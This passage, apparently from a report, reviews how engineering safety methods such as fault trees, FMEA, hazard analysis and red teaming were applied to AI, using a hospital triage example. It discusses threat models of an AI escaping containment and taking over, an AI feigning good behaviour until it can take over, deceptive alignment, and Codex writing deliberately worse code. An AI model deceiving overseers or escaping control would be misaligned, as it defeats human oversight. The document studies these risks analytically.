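| None | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 150 | 15 | 29 |

The extra width avoids another 11 misses a year, and avoiding each one takes about 370 nurse hours. The hospital might do better to use those hours elsewhere.

The new virus is an example of the weakness that Varshney described. If its symptoms look harmless to the model, the two additional patients missed each day may score below 0.1. The narrow band still prevents 33 misses a year, but 186 patients now go undetected. If a separate check for unusual records also sent those two patients to the nurse, the number would fall to about 77. The check would take additional nurse time, and how much would depend on how many healthy people also have unusual records.

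### From strategies to labels

Varshney repeated the four mappings in a longer paper with Homa Alemzadeh, posted in October 2016 and revised in August 2017. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), working more independently of Varshney in the car industry, explicitly followed his scheme in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. Most of them worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, and they wanted to fill gaps in two automotive safety standards, one for malfunctioning electronics and one for systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. They cited Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40 per cent of the first standard's software safety methods do not apply to machine learning.

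Mohseni and colleagues judged that "we are far from reaching" inherently safe AI. Nobody could completely specify a neural network's task, trace its behaviour back to requirements or fully verify it. They concentrated on safe fail and safety margins, and discussed procedural safeguards only briefly, as future work.

Mohseni and colleagues classed software that detects a model's errors while the car is driving as a safe fail method. One established way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run it many times with random parts switched off, but an implementation for a steering network needed 128 runs per estimate, which is too slow for many vehicles. Mohseni and colleagues had instead trained a second "student" network to predict when the steering network would go wrong. They also measured how much this detector improved driving safety, so their work went beyond a change of vocabulary.

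Detecting an error does not put a car in a safe state. One proposed response is to warn the driver, who may not be paying attention. A train can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that papers on automated driving widely used "fail-safe" and related terms without defining them.

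The term "safety margin" changed its meaning when it moved from engineering to AI safety. In engineering, it is spare strength, so engineers want a large one. Mohseni and colleagues describe it as the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance on the open road, so a large margin means that the model does much worse on the road. They list techniques for making models robust to fog, snow and unfamiliar places under this heading. These techniques are useful, but the paper gives no figure for a car to meet like the safety factor a bridge designer chooses and builds to.

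In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a later survey of about 300 papers, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) narrowed the scheme further. They kept inherently safe design, turned the other technical strategies into "enhancing model performance and robustness" and "run-time error detection", and dropped procedural safeguards as a category. They acknowledged that they addressed the dependability of a component, not the safety of a whole system. But they defined dependability as a model's ability to minimise prediction error at test time, which is close to the goal that Varshney had called insufficient.

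Kroll and colleagues object that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functionality, and so shift responsibility onto front-line developers or the people who use the tools. The objection applies to this use of the four strategies. In engineering, each strategy responds to a particular hazard. Listing techniques under "safe fail" doesn't tie them to a hazard, and someone still has to work out what the safe state is. In the hospital, when the model abstains from ranking a patient, that patient is safe only if a nurse is on duty. Otherwise the patient waits without anyone knowing how ill they are, which is the original hazard. In a Carnegie Council talk, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, Varshney encouraged the looser reading by describing safety as "considerations beyond accuracy in machine learning".

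Parts of the scheme remain in use, mostly in work on machines that move. Valentin's *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), a master's thesis written in 2022, applies two of the later categories to a model that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. For inherently safe design, the thesis proposes a model that represents the aircraft's sideways offset and angle separately from irrelevant details such as the time of day, and gives tests that a certifier could run to check the separation. This follows Varshney's advice to exclude non-causal features fairly closely. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) still describes Mohseni's categories, but restores the steps before and after detection by organising its own survey around identifying threats, setting requirements, detecting errors,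 recovering from them and evaluating the result.

Writing on language models borrows the strategies more selectively. Hendrycks's *X-Risk Analysis* has its own list of design principles, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends safety engineering for general-purpose AI under headings such as "safety by design". *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) suggests that a chatbot hand over to a person when it detects an anomaly, and that developers leave a safety margin when choosing training data, to reduce the risk of copyright violations or deliberately corrupted data. Such a margin is closer to those used in engineering, provided the developer excludes some material that would probably have been acceptable.

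## Fault trees and failure mode tables

Before using design principles to choose a kind of protection, engineers have to find out where a system needs it. They have two long-established procedures for this. Fault tree analysis traces an unwanted event back to its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step can go wrong and works out the consequences. In AI safety, existential risk writers adopted fault trees, and the fairness and accountability community adopted FMEA.

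### How a fault tree works

Engineers put the event they want to prevent, called the top event, at the top of a fault tree. Below it they write the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events, until they reach events whose probability they can measure or estimate. The levels are connected by logic gates, either an AND gate, which means the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen, or an OR gate, which means any one of them is enough.

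If the lower events are independent, meaning that one makes the others no more or less likely, the rules for combining their probabilities are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Under the OR rule, the probability that at least one event happens is 1 minus the probability that none does. When the events' probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer.

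In the hospital example, the top event is the hazard, an urgent patient waiting unnoticed. The model's miss (0.05) and the nurse's oversight (0.2) go under an AND gate, which gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per urgent patient. With 20 urgent patients a day, the hazard occurs once every five days on average, as calculated earlier.

The model's misses can have causes of their own. Suppose it misses 2 per cent of urgent patients because their records lack a test result, and 3 per cent because their symptoms are unusual. These two causes go under an OR gate, which gives a miss probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, or about 0.05.

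Even without numbers, analysts can use a finished tree to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The hospital's tree has two: a missing test result plus a nurse's oversight, and unusual symptoms plus a nurse's oversight. Improving the nurse's review would help with both, while better laboratory records would help only with the first.

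The weak point of the calculation is the assumption of independence. Perhaps the hospital measured the nurse's 80 per cent success rate before nurses could see the model's scores. A nurse who sees a low score and trusts it may catch only 30 per cent of the misses. The probability then becomes 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 per urgent patient, or 0.7 patients a day. That is about 256 a year instead of 73, although the tree has the same events and gate. The missing test result could also cause a common-cause failure by misleading both the model and the nurse, since they rely on the same record.

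### Barrett and Baum's tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. Barrett and Baum had already used fault trees to study how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake.

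In the modelled scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent. The fault tree has two main branches under an AND gate. In one, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. In the other, it uses that power unsafely. Each branch requires three conditions, so a catastrophe requires all six.

Further layers break down some of these conditions. People could create a seed AI by designing something new, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way, so those options go under an OR gate. Copying a brain requires scanning it, converting the scan to digital form and running a simulation, so those steps go under an AND gate. Barrett and Baum marked where five kinds of intervention might help, including review boards for risky research, which Yampolskiy and Fox had also proposed.

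In some places, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI changes, and openness to further training. They labelled the gate for these measures "AND/OR?". It should be an AND gate if any one measure is enough to prevent failure, and an OR gate if all four are necessary. If each measure independently had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be about 6 per cent with an AND gate and 94 per cent with an OR gate.

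Barrett and Baum's account of containment also shows how easily AND and OR gates get mixed up. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. The second version makes more sense because the AI has to get past both barriers, one after the other.

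Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in this tree because many of the values were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. In their companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), they acknowledge that there would be no empirical data for much of any such model, so analysts would have to ask experts, whose forecasts about AI have often been wrong. They suggest that AI specialists help design the tree and that specialists in technological forecasting supply the numbers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where both worked, explained in a summary that probabilities would let analysts estimate how much each intervention helps.

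### Putting numbers in the tree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) translated each side's arguments in a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel into illustrative probabilities. Bostrom argues, for example, that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks an AI with bad values would reveal them first, because keeping up a complex deception is hard. Containment is therefore somewhat more likely to fail if Bostrom is right.

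| Condition | Based on Bostrom's arguments | Based on Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | 1 | 1 |
| People create a seed AI | 1 | 1 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 1 | 1 |
| **Catastrophe (product of all six)** | **0.51** | **0.10** |

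Baum and colleagues chose these values themselves, and set three of them to 1 only for convenience. They weighted the two sides by how convincing they found each argument and arrived at about 0.25. They warned that this could be too high by several orders of magnitude, and that considering other experts' positions could move it almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

So 0.25 is not much use as an estimate of risk, but the tree helps show where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. The two totals differ by a factor of about five, and very little of that difference comes from containment. Most of it comes from disagreement over whether people can give an AI safe goals and whether an AI would develop them by itself, so those questions are the most relevant to choosing between the two views.

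Baum and colleagues also found that one decision, how strictly to confine an AI, affects two of the conditions. Strict confinement makes escape harder, but it may also prevent the AI from learning what people value. Suppose that it cuts the chance of containment failing from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.7. The product of the two rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so confinement slightly increases the risk. An analyst who changed only the containment figure would have expected the risk to fall by 40 per cent.

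On the three levels of uptake, this work explained fault trees thoroughly but could not apply them, because superintelligence did not exist. Barrett and Baum thought the method suited the subject anyway, since a catastrophe from superintelligence would involve people, technology and a chain of events, as other technological disasters do. Yampolskiy, who was also involved in this work, had not used any method of this kind in his earlier papers on AI safety engineering.

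*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) continued the attempt to break the problem into parts. It built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and included initial software that could take probability estimates. But it aimed to map the hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic AI risk, not to trace how one system could fail.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubted that analysts could learn much about catastrophic AI risks from fault trees alone, because these risks involve interacting economic and political factors. Neither fault trees nor FMEA was among the ten techniques they recommended to AI developers. One of the ten, bow tie analysis, keeps part of the fault tree approach. Its diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with causes on one side and consequences on the other, and shows the controls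 that might stop each.

### How FMEA works

FMEA is older than the formal study of AI. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), it first appeared in a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, who interviewed 30 practitioners about using it for machine learning, set out seven steps:

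1. List what each component has to do, or each step in a process.
2. List the ways each of these could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify any controls that might catch the failure, and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
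7. Decide what to do about each failure mode, starting with the highest numbers.

A high detection score has to mean that a failure is *hard* to detect, or else the most obvious failures would come out as the riskiest. (Rismani and colleagues describe this scale the other way round, probably by mistake.)

An FMEA of the hospital's ranking system might include these rows, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
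|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks a stroke as routine | Death or lasting disability | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Model ranks a broken wrist too low | Hours of avoidable pain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| Ranking fails to load | Nurse sorts patients by hand, with a short delay | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The table helps people think about each step. It would probably lead the hospital to ask what a nurse should do when the ranking fails to load, which people easily forget when they discuss only the model's accuracy.

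### The trouble with multiplying scores

The stroke and the broken wrist both get 216, though most people would want the hospital to deal with the stroke first. If the wrist problem were slightly more common and scored 7 for occurrence, its number would rise to 252 and it would rank above the stroke.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplication treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown. The team could just as reasonably have given the stroke a severity of 10. The order of severity would stay the same, but the stroke's product would become 240 and the tie would disappear.

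Scales tied to real frequencies have the same problem. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from failures that happen less than 0.01 per cent of the time to those that happen more than 5 per cent of the time. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the risk priority number by 10 but the frequency by at least 500. On the detection scale, the chance of a failure going unnoticed rises from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5, a factor of at least 2,000. The paper also describes the scores as subjective, because reliable data is often missing.

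Its published version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, contains a tie of this kind. In a simplified FMEA of a clinical process with AI support, a clinician can misread the data through human error or because the AI's output was faulty. Both causes have the maximum severity of 10. Faulty AI output scores 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, while human error scores 3 and 4, so multiplying the three scores gives 120 for each cause. Whether the two risks are equal depends on how much more often a cause rated 6 occurs than one rated 3, and how much harder a cause rated 4 is to detect than one rated 2, which can't be determined from the product.

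The same table does show how FMEA can handle machine learning by treating the AI as a single step in the clinical process, so analysts don't have to list the ways the parts of a neural network can fail. The highest score in the AI step is 240, for a model that is not robust, largely because the error would be hard to notice.

A team can avoid the worst effects of multiplication by dealing with the most severe failures first, whatever their overall score. FMEA's practice of examining failures one at a time is harder to fix. The hospital's table could list the model missing a patient and the nurse missing one in separate rows, without anyone noticing that the nurse's mistakes come from trusting the model. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* likewise warns that FMEA cannot detect complex system-level failures.

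### FMEA in an internal audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues included FMEA in a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine the ethical risks of AI products at production scale. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google.

The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors first review the system's intended use and who it might affect. In the mapping stage, they begin the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) while they identify and interview the people who built the system. After collecting the documents on the model and its data, they use the FMEA to decide what to test, and try to provoke the failures it lists. They then update the FMEA with the results. In the final stage, they complete the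 risk analysis and either agree with the engineers on a plan for fixing the problems or advise the company to abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues changed the method by defining failure as a breach of the company's ethical principles, such as fairness or privacy. One real healthcare model used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. It would have passed an FMEA that listed its function as predicting costs, but an auditor who asked whether it treated patients fairly would have been more likely to find the problem.

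They also put the risks in a chart that rates each combination of likelihood and severity as "high", "mid" or "low". The chart leaves out the detection score and avoids multiplying ranks, though someone still has to decide which combinations count as high.

Raji and colleagues demonstrated the audit on an invented company with two clients. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm might separate a family and a missed case might leave a child injured or dead. The auditors might recommend stopping that project. The other client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, which could exclude autistic people or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The auditors propose training the model on more varied faces and letting customers choose whether to use the feature.

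The photo booth is a good example because few people would think to analyse it. But the client is invented, so it can't refuse to hand over documents or argue about a launch date, and those difficulties would matter a great deal in practice. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. They left open how equal a model's performance across groups must be to be acceptable. Their paper explains FMEA and provides templates, but does not apply it to a real product.

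### Fairness versions and later uses

Li and Chignell (2022) adapted the method further in *FMEA-AI*. They wanted companies to identify which groups of users each failure affects, and to build a definition of fairness into the likelihood and severity scores. They defined fairness as "proportional satisfaction of claims", meaning that people should receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claim to it.

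Patients who are equally ill have equal claims to a nurse's attention. Suppose that 15 of the hospital's 20 urgent patients each day belong to one group and 5 to another, and that the model misses 4 per cent of the larger group and 8 per cent of the smaller one. The overall miss rate is still 5 per cent, so an FMEA would need a separate row for each group to show the difference, rather than the usual single row for missed patients.

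Koessler and Schuett credit both papers with adapting and applying FMEA to risks from AI. By a stricter standard, the papers explained FMEA rather than applied it, since Raji and colleagues used invented clients and Li and Chignell proposed their version for companies to adopt. Koessler and Schuett also list a hazard analysis of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex by Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues, which used a different procedure.

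FMEA has since become a fairly standard recommendation. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes it in a collection of responsible AI practices, and its *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* links the method to the European Union's AI Act and an international standard for managing AI. Other writers have borrowed only part of the method. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses "sociotechnical failure modes" to sort incidents that have already happened, whereas engineers list failure modes to prevent them.

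*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry for a more advanced system. The component is a method of training an AI on human feedback, and the failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which the AI only appears to share its developers' goals. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers. A developer could act on that cause, for example by checking whether reviewers can spot deliberately misleading answers. The scores, "catastrophic" for severity and "low but non-zero" for occurrence, are less helpful because they would fit almost any disaster.

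Two later projects applied these ideas. In 2024, *TAI-PRM* reported an FMEA of a computer vision component in a manufacturing project, including ethical failures. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) tested a related method in several case studies, in which analysts discussed each hazard until they agreed on its impact and likelihood. Both appeared after the first frontier safety framework, but they dealt with factories and organisational decisions, so the frameworks probably had little influence on them.

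## The hazard analysis of a code-writing model

In 2021, three years before *TAI-PRM* reported its factory FMEA, OpenAI carried out a hazard analysis of one of its own language models. The model was Codex, which wrote computer programs from descriptions in English. OpenAI had made it by training a GPT model further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while someone types. (OpenAI reused the name for a coding agent in 2025.)

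*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) mostly examines how well Codex could program. The largest version solved 28.8 per cent of a set of short Python problems with one attempt at each. The paper also has a section titled "Broader Impacts and Hazard Analysis". Heidy Khlaaf, one of the paper's authors, was a safety engineer who had audited safety-critical software and worked on systems ranging from drones to nuclear power plants.

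### Seven areas of risk

The section covers over-reliance, misalignment, bias, economic effects, security, environmental effects and legal questions. The evidence is strongest on the topics that Chen and colleagues could study by running experiments on the model.

To study misalignment, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution to each of 30 programming problems with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. When Codex was shown three of these buggy solutions before a new problem, it wrote worse code than when it was shown three correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment rather than incompetence because Codex was capable of better code. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had simply confused Codex, because GitHub contains plenty of bad code.

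To test the security of Codex's code, the researchers generated about 30,000 samples that set up encryption. The code often used settings that cryptographers agree are unsafe, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers also tested whether Codex could help criminals. It did poorly at writing some common kinds of attack but easily produced code to encrypt every file in a directory, a component of ransomware. It never outperformed existing tools at finding vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware.

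The tests for bias were simpler. In one, Codex had to complete a function named "race", and some of its answers offered only the categories "white", "black" and "none".

The evidence on over-reliance is less direct. Chen and colleagues made tasks by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lower case, and found that each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. This shows that Codex makes mistakes a human programmer would not. They did not test whether programmers notice these mistakes, but recommended that others study this.

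The hazard analysis of economic, environmental and legal effects relied mainly on general reasoning and outside figures, such as a study's finding that fewer than 0.1 per cent of outputs matched code from the training data.

The mitigations follow fairly loosely from the hazards. Documentation, careful interface design, code review and output filters might reduce over-reliance, offensive content and insecure code. Vetting users, restricting uses, monitoring and limiting request rates might reduce deliberate misuse.

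Of the three levels of uptake, this is an application, because OpenAI examined a real model and reported what it found. But the findings concern the research models, not the version in Copilot. According to a footnote, the team considered the severity, probability and distribution of harms, but the paper doesn't rate the hazards.

### The 2022 framework

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published the procedure a year later in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). It applies to language models trained specifically to write code, whether customers use them through a product like Copilot or through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. The ratings come largely from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard.

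The analysis begins with an evaluation of what the model can do, an order that Khlaaf and colleagues admitted may seem counter-intuitive. An engineer analysing a pump already knows what pumps do and how they fail, but nobody fully knew this about Codex. They found Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It also failed at programs whose parts run at the same time, and at designs that span several modules.

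They then defined four kinds of loss:

- direct harm, such as injury, damage to property or the denial of an important service
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation
- discriminatory harm
- consequential error, meaning a mistaken belief or judgement that makes someone's life worse

The last category excludes harmless mistakes, such as the wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

Analysts look for hazards in six sources: applications, alignment, system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They rate each hazard's severity from 1 to 4 and its likelihood from A to E, then look up what to do for that combination.

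| | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent (A)** | Stop | Stop | Stop | Management review |
| **Probable (B)** | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Management review |
| **Occasional (C)** | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Acceptable |
| **Remote (D)** | Senior decision | Senior decision | Management review | Acceptable |
| **Improbable (E)** | Management review | Management review | Management review | Acceptable |

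"Stop" means the risk is unacceptable and the company should halt operations and fix the problem at once. "Senior decision" means the risk is undesirable and upper management must accept or reject it. Catastrophic hazards include those that could kill someone, while minor ones cause no long-term harm. Looking up a pair avoids the multiplication of ranks that makes FMEA scores unreliable.

Analysts next choose controls, rate the hazard again and decide how to check that the controls work. One of the sample entries for Codex, slightly condensed, reads:

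| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | Application: use in safety-critical systems |
| Hazard | States or others gain unrestricted ability to build safety-critical systems |
| Trigger | Someone enters a high-level specification for an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes some of it successfully |
| Effects | Malicious groups build such systems more easily, and civilians and soldiers die |
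| First rating | 1E, because Codex can handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks |
| Controls | Limit the rate of requests and the generation of nested or helper functions |
| Rating after controls | 3E |
| Verification | Keep evaluating Codex's capabilities throughout the product's life |

The first rating gives a severity of 1 because a weapon can kill, and a likelihood of E because the capability evaluation showed that Codex could not design one. The second rating is harder to justify, because limiting requests might make a weapon harder to build but would not make it less deadly. The likelihood was already at the bottom of the scale, which may be why the severity changed instead. The change makes no practical difference, since both ratings call for management review. The likelihood rating matters more, because E would no longer be accurate once a model could write larger programs.

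Khlaaf and colleagues published only three such entries and a list of the most pressing hazards, explaining that they lacked space for the rest. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thorough the full analysis was. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Khlaaf (2022) added that both the evaluation and the risk assessment depend on experts interpreting the model's outputs by hand.

### The same bug in two programs

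Another entry covers Codex's tendency to respond to buggy code with more bugs, which Chen and colleagues had measured. Khlaaf and colleagues rated it 2B, which means "stop", and estimated that controls such as automatic security checks would lower the rating to 2C.

But the severity of a bug depends on the program it is in. Suppose Codex writes code to display a long list one page at a time, and an off-by-one error leaves out the last item on each page. In a photo gallery, someone would miss a picture, which would be rated 4B and need only a management review. In the software that shows nurses the hospital's ranking of patients, the same bug could hide a patient having a stroke. That would be rated 1B, and the company should stop at once. A developer selling access to the model through an API may not know which program a customer is writing.

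Both papers acknowledged the problem. Chen and colleagues wrote that effective hazard analysis needs "a contextual approach", and Khlaaf and colleagues declined to rank their mitigations because the right priorities depend on the system. Khlaaf, by then an engineering director at the security company Trail of Bits, went further in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The paper criticised the 2022 framework for leaving it unclear how to assess a model with many applications, and for listing six hazard sources that were too general to guide a systematic search.

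Khlaaf's solution came from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf argued that trying to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task first would be unproductive, and that each intended use needs its own assessment.

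An operating domain for an AI system has five parts: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Analysts go through the combinations of these parts and look for hazards. In Khlaaf's example, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in some patients. Khlaaf rated this hazard 2B.

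A week after the proposal, Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced a commercial risk assessment service, so the proposal also had a practical purpose.

### Difficulties with operating domains

Khlaaf left open the large problem of how to estimate likelihood. Engineers have failure rates for valves and relays, but the likelihood of a machine learning model's failures is hard to estimate from its design, which determines how it learns but not what it learns.

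The search could also become very long. Counting only the main subcategories, Khlaaf lists 8 groups of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. That gives 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations for each of the 17 applications listed. Most combinations would be irrelevant to any given system, but the analysts would need a way to decide which to skip.

An operating domain is also harder to enforce for a language model than for a car. A car can use its location and sensors to detect that it has left the motorway, but a chatbot sold for homework help receives only text, and a pupil can ask it about chest pain. Developers also have little reason to define a narrow domain for a product they want to sell widely. If they never state what a model is for, auditors have little to check. In comments to the NTIA, a US government agency, Trail of Bits argued that without legal standards,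 accountability practices have an effect only when they assess claims that developers have already specified.

Some hazards arise across applications rather than within any one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the example of several banks using GPT-4 to think about economic risks. Their decisions could become correlated and endanger the financial system, even if a separate assessment of each bank found nothing wrong.

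These objections are weaker when the organisation using the model does the analysis. A hospital knows its application, its staff and its patients, so it can rule out most of the combinations. It would still need the developer to tell it what the model can and can't do.

### Red teaming and capability thresholds

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Khlaaf's paper appeared. The model's system card, which describes its risks and safeguards, covers twelve areas, including false statements, weapons, privacy and over-reliance. To explore them, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for what it called red teaming, in which they tried to provoke harmful behaviour in areas that OpenAI expected to be risky. OpenAI repeated the tests as it added safeguards.

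Khlaaf objected to the term "red team". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Looking for harmful outputs is closer to stress testing, and Khlaaf worried that borrowed terms could give people false confidence. OpenAI drew much the same distinction in a footnote and promised to adopt clearer terminology, but kept "red team" in the card for consistency.

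A more important difference between red teaming and hazard analysis is how much the findings depend on who takes part. Red teamers find out what a model will do when someone tries to make it misbehave, which nobody could have worked out on paper. But OpenAI acknowledged that its red teaming was biased towards people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries and towards the concerns of academics and AI companies. A hazard analysis starts from agreed losses, which gives its users a better chance of noticing a subject that none of the participating experts works on. The Federation of American Scientists quoted Aviv Ovadya, a GPT-4 red teamer, as concluding that "red teaming alone is not enough".

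The system card also raises the same problem as the two programs, that harm can depend on context. "I will kill you" is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. OpenAI responded by concentrating on content that could be harmful in any context, such as help with planning an attack. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure measures the model's outputs, and the number of people harmed could have changed by a very different amount. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the model's ability to interpret images, again combined evaluations, expert red teaming and mitigations.

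Formal ratings returned in December with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It uses four levels, from low to critical, to rate each of four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For example, a model is rated medium for biological threats if it gives experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat, and high if it gives such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. OpenAI committed to deploying only models that score medium or below after mitigation, and to developing further only those that score high or below. OpenAI (2025) restated the second rule just over a year later.

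| | Codex paper, 2021 | Framework, 2022 | GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven areas | Six hazard sources | Twelve areas | Four categories of catastrophic risk |
| Severity | Considered but not published | Four categories | No ratings | Built into the capability levels |
| Likelihood | Considered but not published | Five levels | Measured only for unwanted outputs | No scale |
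| Comparison before and after safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for when to stop | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The Preparedness Framework kept the graded levels, the second rating after mitigation and the link between a rating and a decision, but dropped the likelihood scale. Capability largely determined the level in the new framework, whereas in 2022 the capability evaluation was evidence for one of the two ratings. This is more practical because a developer can test whether biology students get further with a model than with a search engine, but nobody knows how often people will try to make biological weapons with a chatbot. Even so, OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative.

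OpenAI also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks outside the four categories. This part of the framework is the closest to hazard identification, but OpenAI did not specify a hazard analysis procedure for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. This narrower scope largely avoids the question of what customers will use a model for, because a biological weapon is catastrophic whichever product helped to make it. But it also excludes most of what the Codex analysis found. Khlaaf and colleagues rated both biased code and buggy code 2B, serious enough to halt operations until the company fixed the problem. OpenAI left bias and false statements to its other safety work, which had no comparable rule for when to stop.

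## STAMP and STPA: safety as a control problem

Khlaaf objected that the 2022 framework's six broad hazard sources could not guide a systematic search. For hazards that come from interactions between the parts of a system, Khlaaf suggested system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method engineers already used. STPA applies STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen that Nancy Leveson developed in the early 2000s and set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World*.

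Engineers who use fault trees or FMEA mostly look for parts that break. Leveson instead attributed accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour" (quoted in Diemert and Weber). A broken part is only one of many ways to lose control of a system.

### How a control loop goes wrong

A heating thermostat is a simple control loop. The thermostat is the controller, and the room is the controlled process. Switching on the boiler is a control action, and the temperature reading is feedback. A controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the process it controls. The thermostat's process model is a single number, the current temperature. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, that number will be too high and the room will go cold, even though the thermostat, boiler and lamp are all working correctly.

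The most likely account of the Mars Polar Lander's loss follows the same pattern. The flight software was the controller, and its process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed. The software therefore shut down the engines, which would have been the right control action after a landing.

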